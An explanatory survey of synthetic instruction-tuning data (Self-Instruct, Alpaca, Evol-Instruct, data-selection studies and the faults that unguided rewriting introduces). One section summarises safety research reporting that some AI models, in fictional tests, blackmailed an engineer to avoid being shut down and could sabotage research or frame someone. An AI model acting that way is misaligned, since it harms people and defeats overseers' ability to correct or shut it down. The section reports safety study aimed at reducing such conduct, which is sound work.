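# Synthetic Instruction Data for Language Models: Quality, Diversity and the Limits of Unguided Rewriting

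## What is instruction data, and how do language models write it?

A language model first learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or may add more questions, since a list of questions is also plausible text. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further on requests paired with good responses. This further training is called instruction tuning, and the pairs are called instruction data.

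Writing such pairs by hand is slow and expensive, so since about 2022 researchers have had language models write them. In one common method, a model repeatedly rewrites simple instructions to make them harder. This produces hundreds of thousands of instructions at modest cost, but some are confused, impossible to answer or hard for no useful reason. Several later methods try to prevent this by guiding the rewriting.

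### From completing text to following instructions

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, tested how well a base model follows instructions. They gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model, written descriptions of 119 language tasks it had not been tuned for. It scored 6.8 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears, in order, in the output. It mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and ran on without stopping. After instruction tuning, the same model scored 39.9.

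A typical pair has the instruction "Name the three Baltic states" and the response "Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania". Training uses many thousands of these. Write $x_k$ for the $k$-th instruction, together with any text it refers to, and $y_{k,1}, \dots, y_{k,T_k}$ for the $T_k$ tokens of its response. The usual training loss over $N$ pairs is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T_1 + \dots + T_N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T_k} \log p(y_{k,t} \mid x_k, y_{k,1:t-1})$$

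where $y_{k,1:t-1}$ stands for the response tokens before the $t$-th, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to a token after reading the instruction and the response so far. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of each token of the response. The instruction enters only as context, and its own tokens add nothing to the sum.

That convention may not be the best one. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models with different loss weights on the instruction and the response, using five base models and three data sets. The usual setting (no weight on the instruction, full weight on the response) did not give the best average score in any of the 15 pairings of model and data set. The best setting beat it by an average of 6.55 percent in relative terms. Some of that margin must come from choosing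 the best of 35 settings on the same tests that measured the gain, but the result is a fair reason to say that the loss falls *mainly* on the response without claiming that it has to.

With synthetic data, this formula trains the student model (the model in training) to reproduce a response model's answers to instructions, not to write the instructions themselves. If an instruction is unclear and the response model guesses at its meaning, the student learns to respond according to that guess.

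Papers in this field often call their aim "alignment". Wang and colleagues use the word for getting a model to follow instructions better, and the evidence of success is usually a score on a test of helpfulness or skill. Safe conduct, such as refusing to assist with a crime, is mostly treated separately, with its own data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of models with published training data, lists safety on its own line in the results. The three safety sets supply about 110,000 of the 2.15 million prompts for instruction tuning, or 5 percent.

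### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

The Self-Instruct method began with 175 tasks that the researchers and their labmates wrote, each with one worked example. GPT-3 then expanded the list in a loop:

1. The model reads eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two from its own earlier output, and writes new ones.
2. It decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers.
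3. It writes a worked example. For classification tasks it writes the answer first and then an input to fit, because in the other order it tends to produce inputs that all have the same answer. For everything else the input comes first.
4. A filter drops any instruction whose ROUGE-L overlap with one already in the pool reaches 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, along with those that mention images or graphs, which the model could not process. The rest join the pool.

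The loop ended with 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200. The instruction described a valid task in 92 percent of cases, but the output was correct and acceptable in only 58 percent, and every part of the example was sound in 54 percent. GPT-3 still improved greatly from training on this material. It scored 39.9, against 40.8 for an early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human-written data.

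Self-Instruct trained a model on instruction data the model had generated itself. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) trained a weaker model on data from a stronger one, which became the usual arrangement. The researchers took the same 175 seeds, simplified the procedure, and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 instructions with responses for less than $500. Training the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model, on this data took three hours and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers compared the two models' answers blind and preferred Alpaca's in 90 cases and text-davinci-003's in 89. They cautioned that this test was limited in scale and diversity, that they had not designed adequate safety measures, and that the model was not ready for general use. Training a model to follow instructions, one sense of "alignment", need not make it safe, the other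 sense.

### Evol-Instruct step by step

Alpaca's instructions were cheap to produce but easy. Human annotators gave a sample of them an average difficulty of 3.15 out of 10, compared with 4.55 for instructions from real conversations that users had shared online. In *WizardLM*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried to make Alpaca's instructions harder automatically, using a rewriting procedure called Evol-Instruct. Most of the later work builds on this procedure.

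Evol-Instruct starts with the 52,000 Alpaca instructions. In each round, a language model is prompted to rewrite every instruction using one of six operations. Five make the instruction more demanding, and the sixth replaces it with a new one.

| Operation | What the prompt asks for | Limit on length |
|---|---|---|
| Add constraints | One more constraint or requirement | 10 to 20 added words |
| Deepen | A question of greater depth and breadth | 10 to 20 added words |
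| Make concrete | Specific concepts in place of general ones | 10 to 20 added words |
| Increase reasoning | An explicit demand for reasoning in several steps | 10 to 20 added words |
| Complicate the input | Data or code to work on, such as XML, a SQL table or a Python script | None stated |
| Create a new instruction | A rarer instruction from the same domain | Similar to the original |

Each of the six operations has an equal chance of being picked. The prompts for the five deepening operations all tell the model to write a more complex version that is harder for AI systems to handle, in most cases only "a bit harder". The new instruction must also be reasonable, and humans must be able to understand and answer it. Xu and colleagues kept the increase small and set the word limit because they expected that a set full of extremely complex instructions would harm the student's performance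 on other tasks. However, the prompt only requests the word limit, and no later step counts the words.

Next, the same model answers the new instruction. For the published data set, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo was both the rewriting model and the response model, and it also did part of the filtering. The filter removes failed rewrites by four rules, one of which is that the new instruction must add something to the old one. An instruction that passes goes into the pool and is the starting point for the next round. When a rewrite fails, the instruction returns to the pool for another try. Argilla's *Create an evol-instruct dataset*, a tutorial from a company that makes data-labelling software, gives the natural reading of this step, which is that the failed text is dropped and the original enters the next round, where a new operation is drawn for it.

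After four rounds, the researchers merged the seeds with the rewrites from every round and shuffled them, which gave about 250,000 instructions. They put the number of model calls at 624,000, which is 52,000 instructions times four rounds times three calls, presumably one to rewrite, one to answer and one to compare the new instruction with the old. If every rewrite had passed the filter, the merged set would have held 260,000 instructions. The filter therefore seems to have rejected only about one rewrite in twenty, though the figures are round.

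The running example in the WizardLM paper starts from "1+1=?". One instruction derived from it asks for the value of x if x^3 + 2x + 3 = 7. This is the kind of result the method is meant to produce, since the question is still short but now requires algebra, and it has a definite answer (about 1.18) that takes some work to find. Another asks how to prove 1 + 1 = 2 "in the Goldbach Conjecture". That conjecture holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, and it provides no setting for such a proof. The instruction is grammatical and looks advanced, and a response model will probably write something in reply. A third asks how many times faster light is than sound in a vacuum, where sound does not travel. The paper uses these examples to illustrate the method, and there is no sign that the researchers regarded the last two as failures.

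### What "unguided" means

Rewriting is unguided when it picks operations at random and uses no score to decide which direction an instruction should take or when to stop rewriting it. Evol-Instruct is unguided in this sense, because it picks each operation regardless of the instruction's topic or earlier rewrites and runs four rounds on every seed. ChatGPT rated the instructions' difficulty, but Xu and colleagues state that they used the ratings only for later analysis, not to guide data generation or training.

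The definition follows a criticism by Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Optimizing Instruction Synthesis*. They attribute failures to operations that do not suit the instruction and to a process that does not stop when it should. Their example also begins with "1+1=", which becomes a perplexing instruction after "add constraints" is drawn several times. If the four draws are independent and each leads to a successful rewrite, about 13 percent of the 52,000 seeds, or nearly 7,000, can be expected to draw "add constraints" at least twice. Whether a second constraint does any harm depends on the instruction, and the procedure includes no way to check this.

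Evol-Instruct does have some controls. Its prompts call for reasonable instructions and small steps, and its filter removes some of the bad rewrites. But the filter passes or rejects each rewrite separately, so it cannot rank two rewrites that both pass or detect that an instruction was at its best two rounds earlier. "Unguided" is therefore a matter of degree, and methods differ in how much judgement they add and where they add it.

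Some reimplementations of Evol-Instruct filter less than the original. Argilla's published code marks the comparison of new and old instructions as not implemented, although its tutorial adds the check back as a separate step. The tutorial also uses only five of the six rewriting operations, omitting "complicate the input" because it needs worked examples in its prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a filter that rejects any rewrite shorter than the original instruction, a rule that does not appear in the WizardLM paper. Results reported for "Evol-Instruct" may therefore come from different versions of the procedure.

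The method is still in use. *WizardCoder* (2023) adapted it to programming, and a related data set, Evol CodeAlpaca, supplies 107,270 of the prompts for instruction tuning in *Olmo 3*. The *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Chinese model, describes how strong models make simple instructions difficult by adding complex constraints. Researchers also use the method as a baseline, as *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) does with a four-round version. *Evolutionary Task Discovery* (2026), which proposes a more structured alternative, describes all methods of this kind as "iterative, heuristic rewriting".

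### How researchers score the results

The usual way to compare two sets of instruction data is to train the same base model on each and test the two students. Many of the tests rely on an LLM judge, a language model that rates an answer or picks the better of two. Five tests recur in this literature:

- AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, and its score is the win rate, the percentage of prompts on which an LLM judge prefers the student's answer to that of a reference model, often text-davinci-003.
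- MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn conversations on subjects from writing to mathematics, and an LLM judge rates each answer from 1 to 10.
- IFEval uses instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words, and so needs no judge.
- GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics with 1,319 word problems.
- HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and its usual score, pass@1, is the percentage that the model solves at the first attempt.

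LLM judges tend to prefer longer responses. *Olmo 3* reports this bias, and its developers limited the difference in length between good and bad answers in part of their later training data to keep the model from becoming wordy. The bias matters for rewritten instructions because an instruction with more demands tends to draw a longer answer, and a student trained on long answers may gain on AlpacaEval for that reason alone. Papers also use different judges. For MT-Bench, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4, Li and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo and Chatterjee and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and the useful comparisons are those within one paper.

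The WizardLM paper makes a fairly clean comparison between rewritten and Alpaca-style instructions. It trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on 70,000 examples drawn at random from its rewritten set, and separately on 70,000 Alpaca-style examples, with ChatGPT writing the responses in both cases. The model trained on rewritten instructions reached a win rate of 75.3 percent on AlpacaEval, against 33.3 percent for the other. It solved 37.2 percent of the problems on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, against 8.4 percent, and scored 24.0 on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, against 9.2. Neither of these two benchmarks relies on a judge, so a judge's preference for long answers cannot explain the differences.

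These scores, from models trained in 2023 and 2024, are long out of date as a measure of what language models can do. In 2025, an intermediate version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, about half the size of WizardLM, scored 91.1 on GSM8K, and the finished model scored 77.2 on a stricter version of HumanEval. Much larger and stronger models have appeared since. A score of 37 on GSM8K is now informative only in comparison with the 8 that the same base model reached after training on easier instructions.

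## How much does the quality of instruction data matter?

The criticism of unguided rewriting assumes that bad instructions do harm. Li and colleagues start from the premise that data quality is essential to successful alignment, which here means following instructions. Three experiments from 2023 popularized this premise, but later, larger experiments support only part of it.

"Quality matters" can mean that a small set of examples is enough, that carefully chosen examples train a better student than the same number drawn at random, or that they train a better student than the whole collection they came from. An experiment can support one of these claims without establishing the others. Only a comparison with a random sample of the same size isolates the effect of careful selection.

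### Three experiments from 2023

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) built LIMA by tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted the prompts to vary but the responses to share one style, that of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43 percent of cases against GPT-4, 58 percent against Google's Bard and 65 percent against text-davinci-003. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model tuned on all 52,000 Alpaca examples.

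Zhou and colleagues explained this by proposing that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities from its initial training on raw text, and that instruction tuning teaches it which style and format to use with users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is correct, a few good examples should be enough for instruction tuning.

The comparison with Alpaca does not isolate the effect of quality, because the two data sets also differ in size, authorship, length and style. Some smaller experiments with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA come closer to isolating it. ChatGPT rated the model's responses half a point higher, on a six-point scale, after training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers than after training on 2,000 unfiltered ones. However, the filter removed answers shorter than 1,200 characters, so length changed along with quality. Training on up to 16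 times as many filtered examples brought no improvement.

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) used a language model instead of a human curator. They had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of each Alpaca response from 0 to 5 and kept the examples that scored at least 4.5, which left 9,229 of 52,002. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on this subset to one trained on the full dataset on all four sets of test prompts. Three human raters compared the 13-billion-parameter versions on 160 prompts, and by majority vote the model trained on the subset won 63 comparisons, lost 33 and tied 64.

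This experiment included a random sample of equal size, and the filtered data beat it, but the margins on standard benchmarks were small. The 7-billion-parameter student trained on the filtered data scored 12.20 on HumanEval, against 11.59 for the one trained on the random sample, a difference of one problem out of 164. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the same two students scored 38.78 and 36.93, but the student trained on all 52,002 examples beat both with 40.86. The filter also removed 88 percent of the coding examples, compared with 82 percent of all examples, and Chen and colleagues attribute the student's weaker coding to this.

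*What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) made the most systematic case for selecting data. Its method, DEITA, ranks examples by predicted complexity and quality and skips those too similar to ones it has already picked. The researchers applied it to a pool of about 300,000 examples, nearly half of them from WizardLM's rewritten data, and trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on the 6,000 it selected. The trained model scored 6.46 on MT-Bench, against 5.84 with 6,000 random examples. Training on only 3,000 selected examples gave results comparable to training on the whole pool. Adding more selected data raised the score at first, then lowered it.

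Liu and colleagues also tested the two earlier approaches, and both did poorly. Selecting examples by ChatGPT's accuracy rating, as AlpaGasus does, gave 5.61 on MT-Bench, below the random sample. To save money, they rated only 50,000 of the 300,000 examples, which limited the choice. Training on the 1,000 LIMA examples gave 4.29. The comparison is unequal, with 1,000 examples against 6,000, but the score is still much lower than the original LIMA study would suggest.

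### Random samples as a rival

Methods for selecting instruction data were mostly developed on small collections. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) compared popular methods across source data sets, sizes and benchmarks, and found that they often failed to beat random selection consistently. Selecting the data could also cost more than training on all of it.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tested selection methods on two much larger pools, OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples from 16 sources, and a set of more than 440,000 English conversations between users and ChatGPT. Nearly all the methods struggled to beat random selection by a significant margin. The researchers tested only methods in which a model scores data without help from a stronger one, because they judged the others, including AlpaGasus and DEITA, too expensive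 at this scale. Their result therefore does not directly contradict the findings for those two methods.

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected training data from a pool of up to 5.8 million examples. In one experiment, they chose 10,000 examples from either the full pool or a random 200,000 of it, trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on them and ran seven tests. The table gives the results for five selection methods. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, measures how badly a model predicts a text. IFD is a ratio that is high when the instruction does little to help a model predict the response. RDS+ selects examples whose internal representations in the model are similar to those of a few sample questions from the target test.

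| How the 10,000 were chosen | Average, pool of 200,000 | Average, pool of 5.8 million | AlpacaEval, larger pool | SQuAD, larger pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 15.1 | 83.6 |
| At random, evenly across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 29.0 | 78.0 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 2.5 | 74.4 |
| Highest IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 44.6 | 46.6 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 88.5 |

RDS+ clearly beat random selection from a large pool. When Ivison and colleagues selected hundreds of thousands of examples or more for several tests at once, RDS+ still led random selection by about two points on average, with less total computation. But RDS+ is given sample test questions, and Self-Instruct and Evol-Instruct are not. Its success shows that relevance to a particular test matters, but relevance is a different property from clarity, correctness or difficulty.

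Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled comparison in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*. They trained 1,070 models by tuning 12 base models of roughly 7 billion parameters on samples from ten data sets, using the same procedure, and reported results mainly for ten of the base models on 12 benchmarks. With 1,000 examples from each source, LIMA gave no substantial gain over Alpaca or UltraChat, a large set of machine-written conversations, despite LIMA's reputation for careful curation.

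Harada and colleagues compared 1,000 examples with 20,000 on three base models and found that the larger sample gave no consistent improvement in accuracy. This supports the "less is more" claim that a small set may be enough, but suggests that the set may not need special curation. The comparison covered only general instruction data and models of one size, so it does not show that 1,000 examples will teach a new and difficult skill.

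Li and colleagues found worse results for LIMA than these. They trained each of four base models separately on the 1,000 LIMA examples and on 1,000 random Alpaca seeds, then compared the resulting models on AlpacaEval.

| Base model | LIMA | Alpaca seeds |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | 40.68 | 45.59 |
| LLaMA3 | 42.98 | 56.27 |
| Phi-3 | 48.36 | 55.22 |
| Mistral | 45.59 | 57.52 |

The plain seeds won in every case. On MT-Bench the same paper gives LIMA the higher score, 6.66 against 5.90, but LIMA's three MT-Bench figures are identical to those of one version of the researchers' own method. This looks like a copying error, so it would be unwise to rely on the comparison. The AlpacaEval result is awkward for a paper that begins by arguing that quality matters, because the human-curated set did worse than the cheap, easily collected data that the paper sets out to improve.

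### What could explain the disagreement?

Selecting 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 keeps the top 5 percent, while selecting them from 5.8 million keeps the top 0.2 percent. Any score measures usefulness with some error, so a stricter cut favours examples whose scores are far too high as well as unusually useful ones. A larger pool should therefore help a method whose score tracks the target and hurt one whose score does not. The averages fit this account, as RDS+ gained four points from the larger pool while IFD and high perplexity lost three or four.

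A large pool also tends to mix many kinds of data, and a single ranking can fill the selection with one kind. Xia and colleagues concluded that quality-based methods did better on small, single-source data sets, while variety mattered more in large, mixed ones. AlpaGasus's loss of coding examples suggests that the problem can appear even in a pool of 52,000 examples.

The measured effect of data selection depends on the test. Selecting by IFD raised the AlpacaEval score from 15.1 to 44.6 but cut the SQuAD score from 83.6 to 46.6. The same selection produced both results because IFD doesn't take the test into account. SQuAD asks for a short answer taken from a passage, while AlpacaEval's judge tends to score longer answers higher. Drawing random examples evenly across sources nearly doubled the AlpacaEval score, although this method doesn't assess quality.

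The test may also explain part of LIMA's poor result in Li and colleagues' comparison. Their reference model on AlpacaEval, text-davinci-003, also wrote the original Alpaca responses, so a model trained on those responses learns to imitate the reference. Training on LIMA instead teaches a model to write like a forum contributor or a how-to article. The original LIMA study used a far larger base model and had human raters compare the answers directly.

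Liu and colleagues tried choosing the examples with the longest responses. In a weaker pool of 100,000 examples, this gave 5.65 on MT-Bench, against 5.67 for their trained quality scorer and 4.93 for random selection, so length alone reproduced almost all of the scorer's gain over random selection. In the stronger pool, choosing by length gave 5.94, the scorer 6.19 and random selection 5.84, so length reproduced less than a third of the gain. The scorer seems to measure something besides length, but how much this adds depends on the pool.

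Judges' preference for long answers probably doesn't fully explain why length helps. Xia and colleagues report that training on long examples also improved results on Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems with definite answers, particularly for the weaker base models. Longer responses also give the student model more tokens to learn from.

The superficial alignment hypothesis suggests that a stronger base model needs less instruction data, so LIMA's 65 billion parameters may have helped it. Later studies mostly used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the evidence within that range is mixed. Li and colleagues found that Alpaca's lead over LIMA was larger on LLaMA3 and Mistral than on the older LLaMA2, which is not what one would expect if stronger models benefited more from LIMA's curation. But DEITA's advantage over random selection, with 10,000 examples each time, grew from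 0.57 points on MT-Bench with the first LLaMA to 1.43 with Mistral.

Harada and colleagues found that the effect of a given data set varied considerably between base models. Low perplexity, meaning that the base model already predicted the data well, was the best general predictor of improvement, and was more reliable than similarity of topic between the data and the test. This finding is consistent with the poor results from selecting high-perplexity examples, both in the table above and in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where such examples typically had very short responses. If this pattern is general, the quality of an example depends partly on the model being trained, and no single ranking of examples can suit every model.

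### Does quality matter for safe conduct?

Zhou and colleagues also tested LIMA's safety. Its training data included 13 examples that refused a harmful request in whole or in part. The resulting model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of synthetic data to see which reduced harmful conduct. They tested the model in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Earlier research at Anthropic had used tests of this kind on AI models, including its own model Claude, and some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

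The researchers first trained on situations resembling the test. They had Claude generate about 10,000 transcripts and kept those in which the assistant declined the harmful option. Training on these reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. The researchers then generated responses with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to reason about its values, and removed those instructions before training. The responses still ended in the correct action but now explained why it was right, and the misconduct rate fell to about 3 percent. A repeat with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every set gave similar results, so the size of the data sets does not explain the difference.

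A less similar data set worked at least as well. In the "difficult advice" set, a user asks for help with an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice in line with Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. The assistant does not face the dilemma itself and takes no action.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct on the test |
|---|---|---|
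| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Situations like the test, correct action | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind, with ethical reasoning | About 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice, without rewriting the prompts | Not stated | 2% |
| Difficult advice, without rewriting the responses | Not stated | 19% |

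The last two rows bear directly on synthetic instruction data. Claude drafted each prompt and revised it, then drafted a response and revised that against the relevant part of the constitution. Skipping the prompt revisions made no clear difference, but skipping the response revisions lost most of the benefit. Response quality therefore mattered more than prompt quality in this experiment, whereas Evol-Instruct revises only the instruction.

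Kutasov and colleagues also used a broader automated audit of Claude's behaviour to check whether the improvement extended beyond the test. The model trained on difficult advice showed the least misaligned behaviour overall. Training on situations like those in the test reduced misconduct on the test but not on the held-out audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on situations like the test.

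Some training material that was not in instruction form also improved behaviour in situations it did not cover. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well. A large, carefully built set of this material reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

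The researchers call data quality and diversity "crucial". By quality they mainly mean better responses, which give reasons as well as taking the correct actions. Their evidence on diversity comes from reinforcement learning, where adding tool descriptions and more varied background instructions sped up improvement on the tests, even though the users' requests stayed the same and the tools were not useful. However, the experiments applied Anthropic's own training methods and tests to its own models, mostly mid-sized and small ones. The researchers also warn that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

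### Quality for a given measure and budget

Liu and colleagues treat selection as a choice of $m$ examples from a pool $X$ that maximises $Q$, the score of the student trained on them. The effect of choosing well can then be written as

$$G = Q(S_{\text{chosen}}) - Q(S_{\text{random}})$$

where both sets contain $m$ examples from $X$ and train the same base model in the same way. "Quality matters" becomes the claim that $G$ is well above zero, and it has a definite meaning only when $X$, $m$, $Q$ and the base model are known. For IFD on the 5.8 million examples, $G$ is plus 29.5 on AlpacaEval and minus 37.0 on SQuAD. An average over several tests depends on which tests go into it.

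Measuring a data budget in examples favours long ones, because 1,000 long responses contain far more training tokens than 1,000 short ones. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, fixed the number of tokens instead and defined quality as usefulness for training within that limit. Of the four simple measures they tried, the length of the response relative to the prompt predicted quality most reliably. If a budget also covers the cost of selecting data, an expensive scorer has to beat random selection when the money saved goes to more training.

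Responses that an LLM judge rates similarly can differ in how well they train a model. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (Ichinose, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares two sets of responses to the same 250,333 instructions. An instruction-tuned model generated the first set normally. The second set was generated by favouring tokens to which this model gave a much higher probability than its own base version did. The aim was to bring out what the model had learned from tuning. An LLM judge gave the two sets similar ratings, but across nine pairings of response model and student model, students trained on the second set averaged 48.9 on WildBench, a test built from real user conversations, compared with 45.3 for the first set. Training on the response the judge rated highest out of five ordinary ones gave an average of 46.6.

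A higher quality rating for rewritten instructions is therefore a reason to expect a better student, but that expectation still has to be tested. A fair test would compare a student trained on guided rewrites with one trained on unguided rewrites of the same seeds, using equal numbers of training tokens and including some benchmarks that do not reward long answers.

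## What is wrong with the instructions that unguided rewriting produces?

Instruction data generated by a language model contains many faults even before anyone rewrites it. In the audit of 200 Self-Instruct examples, 92 percent had a valid task, 79 percent had an input that suited the instruction, and only 58 percent had a correct output. Wang and colleagues thought the faulty examples could still be useful for training because most had the right format or were partly correct.

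At least 34 percent of the sample must have combined a valid task with a bad output, so the instruction was the most reliable part of the data. *Rapidly Developing High-quality Instruction Data and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2024) similarly reports, from a smaller check, that only 6 of 100 Japanese examples made by the Self-Instruct method broke the format of instruction data, though the check did not cover factual accuracy. Rewriting changes the instruction, so it can damage the part of the data that was mostly sound.

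### WizardLM's rules for a failed rewrite

Xu and colleagues count a rewrite as failed in any of four situations:

1. The new instruction adds no information to the old one. ChatGPT decides this by checking whether the two have the same constraints and requirements and the same depth and breadth.
2. The response contains the word "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, which often meant that the model was struggling to answer.
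3. The response consists only of punctuation and stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of".
4. The new instruction contains phrases copied from the rewriting prompt, such as "given prompt" or "rewritten prompt".

ChatGPT's comparison tests whether the new instruction differs from the original, not whether it makes sense. The request to prove 1 + 1 = 2 "in the Goldbach Conjecture" is different from "1+1=?", so it would pass all four rules as long as the response model wrote an answer of ordinary length.

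### Lost objects and missing details

In *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe three common kinds of failure and give rules for recognising each from the response. Their method, Auto Evol-Instruct, counts these failures to choose between versions of the rewriting prompt.

| Failure | Original request | After rewriting | Sign in the response |
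|---|---|---|---|
| No added complexity | Explain why the sun looks red at sunset | A passage about the scattering of light | Opens with words such as "Understood" or "Thank you" and ends with a question mark |
| Missing specification | Fetch the latest world news headlines through an API, an interface between programs | The same, but only US technology news from the past 24 hours | Opens with "Sure" and ends with a question mark |
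| Lost information | Classify a dog, a cat and an ant | Classify "the provided objects" into seven categories by habitat, diet and other criteria | Contains "please provide" |

The label "no added complexity" understates the problem in the sunset case. The rewriting model explained the sunset instead of making the request harder, so its output contained no request. The paper's other four examples of this failure also give an answer instead of a harder request.

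In the news example, the response model generated a question about which news service to use. The original request did not name one either, so the rewriting added filters to a request that was already incomplete. It also produced an odd request for world headlines only from the United States.

The rewritten classification task gave detailed criteria for sorting the three animals but left out the separate input line that listed them in the original. Xu and colleagues evidently anticipated this problem, because WizardLM's prompts for most of the deepening operations include an instruction not to omit the input.

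### Two hundred rewritten arithmetic problems

Zeng and colleagues also had a model rewrite 200 problems from GSM8K, and used a language model to look for faults in the results. Using their own starting prompt rather than WizardLM's, they instructed the model to list ways to make the problem harder, plan the changes, add only 10 to 20 words and review the result for anything unreasonable. Despite this review, the rewritten problems had nine overlapping kinds of fault, including contradictions, unrealistic calculations and irrelevant complications. They give one example of each kind but do not report how common any was.

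In one problem, a restaurant orders 1,000 kilograms of beef at $8 per pound and twice as much chicken. The chicken costs $3 per kilogram in one sentence and $2 in the next. The rewritten version makes the beef "premium" and the chicken "organic", keeps both chicken prices, and includes an instruction to calculate the total with an equation that converts kilograms to pounds the wrong way round. The order costs about $23,600 at the higher chicken price and $21,600 at the lower one, but the equation gives $9,600. It also makes the beef cheaper than the chicken, which contradicts a statement in the problem.

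Both chicken prices are already in the text listed as the original, which was probably the output of an earlier round, but the model that looked for faults attributed the second price to the latest rewrite. A contradiction can therefore survive a round of rewriting, and a model can detect it without correctly identifying its source.

Another problem is to work out how many crackers a person called Nedy ate in a week. In the rewritten version, Nedy has to wait until after 5 pm, then eat blindfolded on one foot while saying the alphabet in reverse, none of which affects the calculation. A less conspicuous change matters more, because it replaces a known 800 grams with an unknown *y*. The original problem already had no numerical answer, since the amounts for the last three days depended on an unknown *x*. The rewrite made it even less complete by changing the total from 800 + 3*x* to *y* +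 3*x*.

A third problem became easier. The original problem was to find how far under his $130 budget Marcus would be if he bought $120 shoes at a 30 percent discount, and the correct answer is $46. The rewritten version includes a calculation of the saving, with a result of $36.43, and ends without a question.

### Harder problems and longer ones

One way to tell whether a rewrite has made a problem harder or only wordier is to compare the solutions before and after. In a simple GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver must find the total. In one rewrite produced by the same starting prompt, Natalia "managed to distribute" clips to "48 individuals categorized as friends", and the solver must find the "cumulative total". The problem takes longer to read but requires no more reasoning, since the solution is still 48 + 24 = 72. By contrast,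 going from "1+1=?" to a cubic equation adds necessary steps to the solution.

Added constraints are harder to classify. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025), by the UTU Team at Tencent, includes a generated instruction about learning to code with Scratch, a programming tool for children. The instruction asks for an explanation and a game, but the response must not use the word "game". The response must also contain the word "digital", have exactly four bullet points and end with a postscript. These constraints make the task harder and may teach a model to track several requirements at once. However, they do not require it to understand more about coding, and the ban on "game" interferes with the request.

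WizardLM's filter cannot separate the two kinds of change, since standing on one foot is a new constraint and would count as added information. WizardLM's difficulty ratings have a similar weakness. They combine difficulty and complexity in one score, and the rating prompt includes no check that the question has an answer.

*Code2Math* (2026) tested difficulty more directly by having AI agents that can run code rewrite mathematics problems, which other models then tried to solve. In 338 cases, a model had solved the original and both an LLM judge and human annotators considered the new version valid. The model failed on the new version in 166 of these cases, or 49 percent. The validity check matters because models also fail on impossible problems. Some of the failures may still be chance, since a model that solves a problem once can fail on a second attempt.

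### What the filters miss and what they wrongly remove

Most of the rules above work only if the response mentions the problem in predictable words. Both WizardLM's rule and Auto Evol-Instruct's would catch the missing animals, because the response was under 80 words, included an apology and asked the user to "please provide" the objects. These rules would miss the restaurant order if the response model simply picked a chicken price and calculated a total.

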